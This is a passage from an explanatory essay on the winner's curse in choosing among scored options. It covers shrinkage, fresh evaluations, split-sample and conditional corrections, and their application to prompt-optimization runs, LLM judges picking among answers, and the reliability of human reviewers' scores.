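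Ben-Haim proposes a method without a prior, in which the chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan that would still reach it under the largest errors. Each plan is rated by subtracting the minimum from its score and dividing by a measure of the score's uncertainty. If the committee needs a plan worth at least 5 and uses σ as that measure, plan A gets (9 − 5)/3 ≈ 1.3 and plan B gets (7 − 5)/1 = 2, so it should choose plan B. If the minimum is 6.5, plan A gets 0.83 and plan B gets 0.5, so it should choose plan A. The choice switches at a minimum of 6. The committee avoids guessing a prior mean, but its choice is just as sensitive to the minimum as it would be to that mean, and it still needs to know how uncertain each score is.

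One reply to the objection is that taking scores at face value also amounts to using a prior, an infinitely wide one with w′ = 1. By the formula for the remaining overstatement, a guessed weight w′ gives a better forecast than the raw score whenever it is between 2w − 1 and 1. If true values and errors have equal variance, w = 0.5 and any guess between 0 and 1 is an improvement. If the scores are reliable, with w = 0.9, the guess has to be between 0.8 and 1. So even a crude prior improves forecasts when scores are noisy, but it can make them worse when scores are reliable.

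The manager can also calculate the result for several priors. If she thinks w is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the proposal that scored 245 has a posterior mean between 188 and 226. It would be worth adopting across this whole range if it cost 160 a year, but if it cost 210, the decision would depend on her guess for w.

Mudd and colleagues recommend checking the model by simulating scores from it and comparing them with the real ones. This can reveal a prior with the wrong mean or shape. But the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of their variance comes from real differences between plans. A company whose scores have a standard deviation of 50 might have τ = 40 and σ = 30, or τ = 30 and σ = 40. If the distributions are normal, the scores have the same distribution in both cases, but w is 0.64 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

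To tell them apart, the manager could have two analysts score each proposal independently. Half the average squared difference between their scores estimates σ², and subtracting this from the variance of the scores gives τ². Any error both analysts share, such as the same wrong fuel price, would not show up in the difference.

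## Checking the winner with a fresh evaluation

Shrinkage depends on the prior, and the manager may not trust hers. She can instead pay a second analyst to study the winning proposal from scratch. A fresh evaluation is a score made after the choice, using evidence that played no part in it. If its error averages zero, the fresh score will on average equal the winner's true value, no matter how many proposals she compared.

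### Why the second score is unbiased

The second analyst doesn't have to be better than the first. Suppose both use the same method and make errors of the same typical size. The proposal won partly because the first analyst overestimated it. The second analyst evaluated it only after the manager had chosen, so any error in that evaluation can't have affected her choice.

1. Hold the true values and the first scores fixed. The winner is then one particular proposal.
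2. The second analyst's error averages zero for any particular proposal. If her errors are independent of the first analyst's, this stays true whatever the first scores were.
3. The fresh score therefore averages the winner's true value for this set of first scores, and for every other set.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans, their spread or the shape of the error distribution. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the highest of 1,000 scores averaged 8.3, but a fresh score from the same scorer would average 0.65, the winner's average true value. The chooser would still have a poor plan, but she would probably find out before adopting it, without needing to know anything about the tail.

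### Ten proposals, one of them scored twice

Suppose the manager receives ten proposals this year. The table shows their true values, which she can't see, and the first analyst's scores.

| Proposal | True value | First score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 125 | +15 |
| 2 | 205 | 189 | −16 |
| 3 | 160 | 122 | −38 |
| 4 | 185 | 231 | +46 |
| 5 | 140 | 149 | +9 |
| 6 | 90 | 65 | −25 |
| 7 | 150 | 181 | +31 |
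| 8 | 215 | 164 | −51 |
| 9 | 125 | 128 | +3 |
| 10 | 120 | 146 | +26 |

The errors sum to zero and their standard deviation is 30. Proposal 4 wins with 231, and the second analyst then scores it at 173. The first score was 46 too high and the fresh score is 12 too low. The fresh score is unbiased, but it comes from a single study whose error has a standard deviation of 30.

Over many years with ten proposals each, with τ = 40, the winner's first score would average 227 and its fresh score 199, which is also its average true value. The fresh score would be lower than the first about three times in four. Selection alone explains the average drop of 28.

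The manager could also average the two scores, which gives 202. Over many years, the averaged score keeps about 14 of the first score's overstatement, or half of it, but it is still more accurate here than either score alone. The square root of the average squared error is 38 for the first score, 30 for the fresh score and 24 for the averaged score. With a hundred proposals, the averaged score and the fresh score are about equally accurate, and with a thousand the fresh score is better. If the manager trusts her prior, she can combine it with both scores, which gives 191 this year and a typical error of 19.

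A fresh evaluation takes little work compared with the first round, because it covers one proposal instead of ten. It is most useful for deciding whether to adopt any proposal. In the earlier example of three proposals that would each save 150 and cost 160, the planner adopted a losing proposal about 75% of the time. If she also required a fresh score above 160, this would fall to about 28%.

### Splitting the evidence

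When all the evidence arrives at once, as in an online experiment that has already ended, the analyst can divide the visitors at random into two halves, choose the winner on the first half and estimate its value from the second. The second half is a fresh evaluation, so its estimate of the chosen option's value is unbiased.

That option may be a worse one, because half the evidence makes the scores noisier. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the average loss for two options. If their true values differ by Δ and each score based on all the evidence has error σ, then

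loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)) when choosing on all the evidence

loss = Δ × Φ(−Δ/(2σ)) when choosing on half of it.

As before, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x, so each formula multiplies the gap by the chance of picking the worse option. The table uses σ = 30.

| Gap between the two options | Average loss, all the evidence | Average loss, half the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
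| 30 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 120 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Splitting the evidence lowers the winner's average true value only slightly when the options are close in value or very far apart. With the manager's ten proposals, choosing on half the evidence lowers it from 199 to 192.

The estimate is also less precise, because a score based on half the evidence has σ = 42. The second-half evidence on the nine losers goes unused. If the manager could direct the second half of the work after seeing the first-half results, she would put all of it into the winner, and σ would fall to about 13.

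In cross-fitting, the analyst chooses an option using the first half of the data and estimates its value on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data, but the analyst may choose a different option on each half, in which case the average doesn't estimate the value of either one.

### Estimates that allow for which option won

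Andrews and colleagues use all the evidence both to choose the winner and to estimate its value, then correct its score by calculation. Their method needs no prior for the true values, but the errors must be roughly normal and of known size. The calculation for proposal 4, whose closest rival scored 189, follows.

1. If proposal 4 had scored below 189, another proposal would have won. Given that it won against a rival at 189, its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 189 cut off.
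2. For each possible true value of proposal 4, one can calculate the chance that a score from this cut-off distribution is below 231.
3. The estimate is the true value that makes this chance 50%. The ends of the 95% interval are the true values that make it 97.5% and 2.5%.

The estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option wins. In the next table, the winning score stays at 231 and the runner-up's score varies.

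| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | 231 | 170 to 290 |
| 189 | 227 | 141 to 290 |
| 201 | 222 | 113 to 289 |
| 221 | 176 | −103 to 281 |

The ordinary interval is 172 to 290 in every row. When one option is far ahead, the correction almost vanishes because luck is unlikely to have decided the winner. When the top scores are close, the corrected interval becomes very wide. A poor plan that scores above a high cutoff usually does so by only a little, so a score just above the cutoff is compatible with a large range of true values. The average length of the corrected intervals is infinite.

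For this year's proposals, the conditional method gives a corrected estimate of 227, but the true value is 185. The method uses only the winner's lead over the runner-up, so it barely corrects the estimate for a lucky winner with a large lead. Shrinkage gives 202 because it also uses the average of 150 for proposals at this company.

If ten plans are equally good, the uncorrected 95% interval contains the winner's true value 78% of the time, and with fifty plans only 28%. A simple alternative, projection, widens the interval until such intervals would cover every plan's true value at once. For ten plans this gives 231 ± 84, or 147 to 315, however close the other plans' estimates were. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which applies the conditional calculation but rules out true values outside a very wide projection interval. Its coverage is correct on average over the options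 that might win, though not for each winner separately. In simulations based on their two applications, the hybrid intervals were usually shorter than both the conditional and the projection intervals.

One application was an experiment on matching offers in charitable fundraising. The corrected estimate for the best-performing offer fell below the lower end of the ordinary interval. The other was a choice of neighborhoods based on estimated economic mobility. Shrinkage with a normal prior reduced the bias in the simulations but didn't remove it. The corrected estimates for the real neighborhoods were lower and less certain than the ordinary ones, but were still strong evidence of gains from moving there.

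### Three aims, three corrections

*Valuing Winners* separates three quantities that a correction might target, and this year's proposals illustrate all three. The winning score of 231 exceeds the chosen proposal's true value by 46, which is the overstatement, and exceeds the value of the best proposal, number 8, by 16. The difference between these two amounts, 30, is the loss from not choosing proposal 8, which the paper calls regret.

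An agency that will run the chosen program needs an accurate value for that program. Berman and colleagues suggest a company that keeps experimenting should care more about the value of the best option. Someone who only wants a good choice should minimize regret, which doesn't depend on the reported estimate.

They compared the corrections by simulating experiments on two options, with 20 to 100 people in total and 20,000 runs per setting. One correction, the bootstrap, imitates the selection. The analyst draws a new sample at random from the people in the experiment, picks a winner again, and records how far its average exceeds the same option's average in the original data. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the overstatement to subtract. A variant targets the value of the best option. The table shows which method they recommend for removing bias and which for regret, with the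 gap in standard deviations of individual people's outcomes.

| Gap between the options | Value of the chosen option | Value of the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Choose on all the evidence |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | Choose on all the evidence |

With 50 people per option, a gap of 0.8 is almost six times the standard error of each option's average, so the better option nearly always wins and there is little overestimation to correct.

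Removing bias usually adds noise. Cross-fitting had a higher average squared error than the bootstrap when the options were close, and the raw score often had the lowest error when one option was clearly ahead. The added noise matters when a company tests a challenger against its existing version, because a corrected estimate may be too uncertain to show that the challenger is better. Berman and colleagues also ran simulations matched to data from a commercial testing platform. Choosing on all the evidence gave the lowest regret for every number of options tested, from two to ten. A chooser can therefore pick the winner using all the evidence, then correct its estimated value with the bootstrap, which doesn't change the choice.

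*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a related method to public leaderboards of language models. It repeatedly draws a smaller sample of the test tasks and ranks all the models on each one. This gives a correction for the top score and shows how often each model would hold each rank.

### When a search has already used the test questions

Developers often try many instructions for a language model and keep the version that does best on a set of benchmark questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the questions are then used both to choose which version to report and to measure its performance. The developer may want to know how well a version tuned this way would do on new questions, but the winning score doesn't measure that.

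Their method, SIREN, starts when the tuning has finished:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of versions and takes a separate set of questions that the tuning never used.
2. She splits these questions at random into two halves and scores every version on the first half. Better versions get larger weights.
3. She scores the versions on the second half and takes the weighted average.
4. She repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. Randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times shows how uncertain the final figure is.

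The weights replace a single pick because the pick can change from one split to the next when two versions are nearly equal. In simulations of such near-ties, 95% intervals based on a single pick contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The highest raw score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

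This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule. With the setting in these experiments, a version that answers 40% of questions correctly gets only about 10% more weight than one that answers 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best version should beat it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the value of what it would deploy, the average errors were 0.22 points for the raw winning score and 0.24 for SIREN. In 165 of the 176 cases, both were right about whether tuning had beaten the default instructions. Using a separate set of questions had apparently already removed most of the problem.

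### Errors that both scorings share

A fresh evaluation removes only the error specific to the first scoring. Suppose both analysts overestimate the future price of fuel. Both will then overrate the proposals that save fuel, and one of those is likely to win. If the two analysts' errors for the same proposal are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the second error averages r times the first, so the fresh score keeps a share r of the overstatement. With r = 0.5, the manager's overstatement of 28 would shrink to about 14.

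In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study this problem in decisions that rely on a prediction model. An organization trains a model on past records, uses it to choose actions, and then uses a model to estimate the benefit of those actions. Splitting the records and training a second model for the estimate solves the problem if the predictions are unbiased, but not if both models are wrong in the same way.

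In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with its size, peaks at 100 when the size is 99% of the maximum, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data from randomly chosen sizes, and the line's typical error is only about 6. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses the maximum size and predicts a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction.

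Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programs range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could have produced those estimates even if there were no gains, but it doesn't show that the gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind the published estimates produced new ones that don't rely on a prediction model.

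Such estimates use recorded outcomes. If past actions were assigned at random, an analyst can take the results of people who happened to receive the action the new policy would have chosen, and weight them to represent everyone. The manager could similarly try proposal 4 at one depot and measure the saving, instead of asking for another forecast.

### Using a fresh score to choose again

Suppose the manager dislikes the fresh score of 173 and asks the second analyst to score the next two proposals as well, then picks the highest of the three fresh scores. The new evidence may well improve her choice. But the highest fresh score is again too high on average, by 25 if the three are equally good. She would need a third study to learn what her new choice is worth.

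Rejecting a plan because of a low fresh score introduces the satisficer's curse. In the example of proposals that save 150 and cost 160, the fresh scores above 160 overestimate the savings by about 31 on average. The check prevents many bad adoptions, but the planner should not put the score that passed it into next year's budget.

Reusing one set of test questions is harder to notice. Reserving the questions protects only the first decision that depends on them. If a developer checks every new version against the same reserved questions and keeps a version only when its score rises, the questions become part of the search, and the last version's score is partly luck, like that of the assistant's final draft of the depot proposal.

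## What happens when AI systems select among AI outputs

In October 2026, Hu and Tang published experiments that measure how much luck builds up in a score when a program reuses one set of test questions to choose among a model's rewrites of its own instructions.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question," and lasted 20 rounds. A round had three steps:

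1. The model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had answered wrongly. It then wrote four rewrites of the instruction.
2. A program tried each rewrite on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, called selection items, and scored it by the percentage of correct answers.
3. If the highest-scoring rewrite beat the current instruction, it took its place. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.

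They also measured accuracy on 600 items that the program never used for selection. The gain on these items has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points, so it can stand in for the true value.

The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The models were small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and repeated each setting eight times. In the table, the real gain is the rise in held-out accuracy from the first instruction to the last. The overstatement is the last instruction's score on the selection items minus its held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

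| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 64 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 64 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

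The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. In the Banking77 runs with 16 items, scores on the selection items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so anyone relying on the program's own log would have wrongly concluded that accuracy was improving.

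A score based on 16 questions is very noisy. If an instruction leads to correct answers half the time, its score has a standard deviation of 12.5 points on 16 questions, compared with 3.1 points on 256. A run compares about 80 rewrites. If they were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best score on 16 questions would be about 30 points too high. The measured overstatement was smaller, probably because the rewrites shared some of their errors and most were worse than the instruction they were compared with.

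Hu and Tang checked this in separate runs by scoring every rewrite on held-out items. The first round's rewrites usually helped on TREC. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse.

Using more selection items led to better final instructions on TREC. It made no clear difference on the other two tasks, where few rewrites helped.

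### How well the selection model predicted the overstatement

Hu and Tang's version of the normal model, in which the four rewrites share part of their error, predicts how much of the winner's lead over its round's average is real. They tested it by splitting the held-out items at random, picking each round's best rewrite on one part, and measuring its lead again on the other. With 16 items, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51% across nine combinations of models and tasks. For selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted share was off by 0.064 on average. It tended to be too high where a few extremely bad rewrites gave the true effects a heavy tail. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one reduced the average error to 0.034. The test favored the model because its inputs came from the same data.

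A harder test used a prior from earlier pilot runs to predict how much each accepted rewrite's measured gain would exceed its real gain. The next table separates rewrites the program accepted in the first round from those it accepted after an earlier rewrite had replaced the starting instruction.

| Selection items | First round, measured | First round, predicted | After an earlier acceptance, measured | After an earlier acceptance, predicted |
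|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The first-round predictions were close on average but much less accurate for individual settings. With 16 items, the smaller model's gains were too high by an average of 1.9 points on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0. Each of these averages covers only four to six rewrites.

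In later rounds the predictions were about twice the measured values. The model assumes new questions in every round, but the program reused the old ones, so the current instruction already had a lucky score. If that score is 10 points too high and a new rewrite's score is 14 points too high, the measured gain is only 4 points too high. Hu and Tang considered the pattern consistent with lock-in, in which an instruction's lucky score makes it harder to replace, but their experiments did not isolate the cause.

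These smaller errors add up over a run. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was overstated by an average of 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three rounds, and by 13.6 points more in the last ten.

Drawing new selection items every round would prevent lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items, and the final instructions had a smaller real gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3 for reused items. With new items, the program accepted twice as many rewrites, and a larger share of them were harmful. When most rewrites are bad, an instruction with a lucky score can protect a run from them. But the comparison had only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new items also produced fewer usable rewrites per round.

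### Newer models and prompt optimizers

The pattern persisted with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from one sentence, the program made nearly all of its progress in the first round. Hu and Tang then started it from a competent instruction, as a developer with a working system would. With 16 selection items, the program reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, it reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing results from the other half, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

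They also tested two prompt optimizers, which are programs that search for better instructions. In GEPA, a model revises the instructions based on failures, and the program returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions at the start and searches among them. In both cases a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the instructions for Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points.

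| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain | Difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
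| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. All the GEPA runs in the table had the same total number of scored answers, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 versions with the small set, compared with 9 with the large one. The wider search made up for the noisier scores, but the reported gain with 16 items was 19 to 27 points too high. MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same list of instructions with either set, so a larger set could only improve the choice, and on TREC it doubled the real gain.

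The selection model correctly predicted that the difference would shrink with more validation items, but it often got the size wrong. Where GEPA's error was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA builds new versions from ones that already did well on the validation set, so its pool has been through one selection before the final choice. MIPROv2's error on TREC with 16 items was smaller than predicted. With so few items, several instructions can tie for the best score, and the normal model does not account for ties.

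This concerns the validation scores that a developer sees during the search. It does not contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

### Testing the corrections

A program can use its own records to estimate how far to shrink its scores. The rewrites in a round all answer the same questions, so comparing their answers item by item shows how much their scores would vary by chance. Subtracting this chance variance from the observed variance of the scores leaves the variance of the real differences. With 16 items, the winners' measured leads over their rounds' averages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them with this estimate brought the average lead within 0.6 points of the real one. The estimate from a single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 in the shrinkage weight.

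Hu and Tang then compared ways to report a whole run's gain. One was to shrink the lead of every accepted rewrite. Another was an audit, which evaluated the starting and current instructions again on items the program had never used. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Way of reporting the gain | Extra answers to score | Average error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
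|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Shrinkage nearly eliminated the average error across 151 runs, but only because errors in different settings canceled out. Within a single setting, the shrunken estimates averaged anywhere from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. On TREC, shrinkage reduced the estimated gains too much, since the first accepted rewrites were large real improvements. On Banking77 and GSM8K, it reduced them too little, because much of the error was chance error in the current instruction's score. That error shifts the measured gains of all four rewrites together, so pulling them toward the round's average doesn't remove it.

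The 64-item audit reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that the search used. The remaining error is still almost as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. With 256 selection items, the uncorrected report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit.

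These methods correct the report but leave the choice alone. Hu and Tang also tested three stricter rules for deciding whether to accept the best rewrite:

- The McNemar test looks only at questions that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong. It accepts the rewrite if it wins so many of these that chance would explain it less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
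- The Bayes gate accepts the rewrite with the highest posterior mean gain if that gain and the measured one are both positive. Its prior comes from pilot runs.

The Bayes gate can be very strict. In the pilot runs for the smaller model on TREC, rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. If errors are independent and the measured gain on 16 items has a σ of about 10 points, the posterior mean is positive only if the measured gain is above about 18 points. The gate therefore requires three more correct answers out of 16, while greedy acceptance requires one. With 256 items, the threshold would be only about 1 point.

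Hu and Tang tested the rules on single decisions, with new items for each decision, and in complete runs with reused items. The table shows the results with 16 items, in percentage points. The complete-run figures are averages over the four settings of the main study.

| Rule | Average change in accuracy from one decision | Final gain in complete runs, compared with greedy acceptance |
|---|---|---|
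| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | 0 |
| McNemar test | +0.06 | −5.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | −1.6 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | −2.1 |

All three rules did better than greedy acceptance on single decisions, mainly because they accepted fewer rewrites. The Bayes gate accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful.

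None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over complete runs. For the Bayes gate, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better. With 16 items, the McNemar test was so strict that it accepted only three rewrites in sixteen runs on TREC, where real improvements were available. Lock-in may explain why the rules helped with single decisions but not with complete runs. Reusing items already makes greedy acceptance cautious, and more caution can block real improvements.

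The Bayes gate did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from one pilot run. In single-decision tests, a prior from a different model on the same task still prevented the losses that greedy acceptance caused. A prior from a different task also helped, but the gate then did no better than the McNemar test. A prior for one kind of rewrite may therefore help little with another.

These experiments used small models, and the candidates were short instructions for tasks with known answers. Plans seldom have known answers to check against, so a program that ranks them usually has to rely on another model's evaluation.

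### Agreement overall and within a prompt

Developers often check a model judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with reference scores over many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can do fairly well on this check and still be poor at choosing among answers to one prompt.

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 served as the judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg took them as given. Over all prompts and answers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. But picking the answer with the judge's highest score captured only 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have given over a random one. The judge's top-scored answer was the best one 32% of the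 time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Overall correlation mixes agreement about which questions are harder with agreement about which answers to the same question are better. Suppose the reference scores for four answers to an easy question are 92, 90, 88 and 86, and those for a hard question are 44, 42, 40 and 38. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question 90 and every answer to the hard one 40 has an overall correlation above 0.99. Its scores correctly reflect that one question is harder, but they can't help anyone choose between answers to the same question. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

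To measure agreement within prompts, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and found a correlation of only 0.27. In the normal model, the ratio of the winner's real gain to the best candidate's, κ_K τ, is τ/√(τ² + σ²), which is also the correlation between scores and true values. A correlation of 0.27 should therefore capture roughly 27% of the available gain, close to the 21% he measured. The estimate from the overall correlation would have been 47%. The shrinkage weight w is the square of the correlation, so it would be about 0.07 within a prompt, compared with 0.22 overall.

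Ties probably explain part of the remaining shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. When the top answers tie, the choice among them is random.

Landesberg then showed the same judge two answers at a time and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the available gain captured from 21% to 61% and cut ties from 60% to 4%. Scoring the answers separately had produced ties on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favored one answer. When comparing directly, the judge chose a winner in nearly all of these pairs, and its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. The judge could apparently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect.

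The improvement is probably smaller in practice. Five hundred of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which is easy to reject, and Landesberg reports that the advantage did not always hold in stricter tests with four answers. The number of comparisons needed to cover every pair also grows quickly, from 6 for four answers to 1,225 for fifty plans. Pairwise comparisons also do not estimate how good the winning plan is.

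### Picking the sound research report

Research agents are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports, so their output is closer to a plan than a chatbot's answer is. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges notice flaws in this kind of work. They took records of agents' research and final reports and had a language model insert one flaw into each, such as a swapped citation or a false claim. Two human annotators checked that the flaw was present in the altered version and absent from the original. A judge passed if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

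The fourteen judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best passed 45.7% of the tests on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on final reports. These rates are not comparable to the 50% that guessing would give, because a judge failed a test if it gave both versions the same score. A judge could therefore fail most tests without ever preferring the flawed version.

Judges did worse when they had to choose the original from a set with four to seven flawed versions of it than when they compared it with just one. The drop was larger for records of the research process than for final reports. Wang and colleagues conclude that judge scores are less reliable for picking the best of several candidates than for comparing two. However, a judge that assigned scores at random without ties would pass half of the tests on pairs, but would pick the original from a set of five to eight only 12.5%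 to 20% of the time. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that larger sets made the judges' scores worse.

Judges found more flaws when they scored one step or passage at a time. With a list of scoring criteria, GPT-5.4's pass rate on final reports rose from 38% to 55%. But the test showed the judge the altered passage directly. A reviewer of a real report would not know where the flaw was and would need every passage scored, risking a false alarm in each. A few flaws, such as drifting off topic, were easier to notice in the full text. The flaws were artificial and mostly small, so judges might do better when comparing plans that differ more. Newer models than those in this May 2026 study might also do better.

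### Limiting what a judge can overrule

A judge should at least choose better than a method that uses no judge. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. They took four answers per question from small language models and compared the choice of a 7-billion-parameter model judge with the most common answer. On 500 GSM8K problems, the judge's choice was right 56.8% of the time and the most common answer 55.8%. On 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, the judge's choice was right on one more question than the most common answer was.

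On a separate set of 30 HotpotQA questions, the judge's choices were right three times and the majority's six times. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad call the judge actively harmful on this evidence, but a difference of three questions could easily be due to chance.

They then restricted when the judge could overrule the most common answer. On HotpotQA, the judge's choice could replace that answer only if the choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared, a newly written answer that did appear could be used instead. This raised the number of correct answers from 47 to 52 out of 300. On GSM8K, a newly derived answer replaced the most common one if it came with a consistency check, and accuracy rose to 58.2%. They attribute the improvement to restricting the judge. But the new rules could also return answers that were not among the original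 four, which neither the unrestricted judge nor the majority vote could do. Some of the gain may have come from those answers, particularly on GSM8K, where the rule didn't use the judge's preferred answer at all.

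## How much error there is in human scores of plans

To shrink a human reviewer's scores, the manager needs estimates of τ and σ. The manager can get both by having two people score the same plans, but only if the two make different mistakes.

### Scoring the same plans twice

Suppose the manager picks fifty past proposals at random and has two analysts score each one without seeing the other's scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the reliability, r, of a single analyst's scores.

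If the analysts' errors are independent of each other and of the true values, the two scores for a proposal share only its true value, so their covariance is τ². Dividing this by the variance of the scores gives their correlation, r = τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the shrinkage weight w. If the scores have a standard deviation of 50 and r is 0.64, then τ² is 0.64 × 2,500 = 1,600 and σ² is the remaining 900. With fifty proposals, the estimate of r would typically be off by about 0.08.

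Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers divides the error variance by k, which raises the reliability to

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. If one reviewer's r is 0.25, the average of four reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.57, and averaging nine reviewers' scores raises it to 0.75.

The proposals have to come from the population that the manager will choose from. If the analysts rescored only a shortlist, the true values would vary less and r would be lower. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* mentions seven earlier studies of grant applications with reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50. Several used only a restricted range, such as the top 18%, and researchers who used the full range found higher reliabilities.

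One analyst could also score the same proposals twice, some months apart. Comparing the two sets of scores would not reveal any mistake the analyst makes both times, such as overrating proposals that involve new software.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

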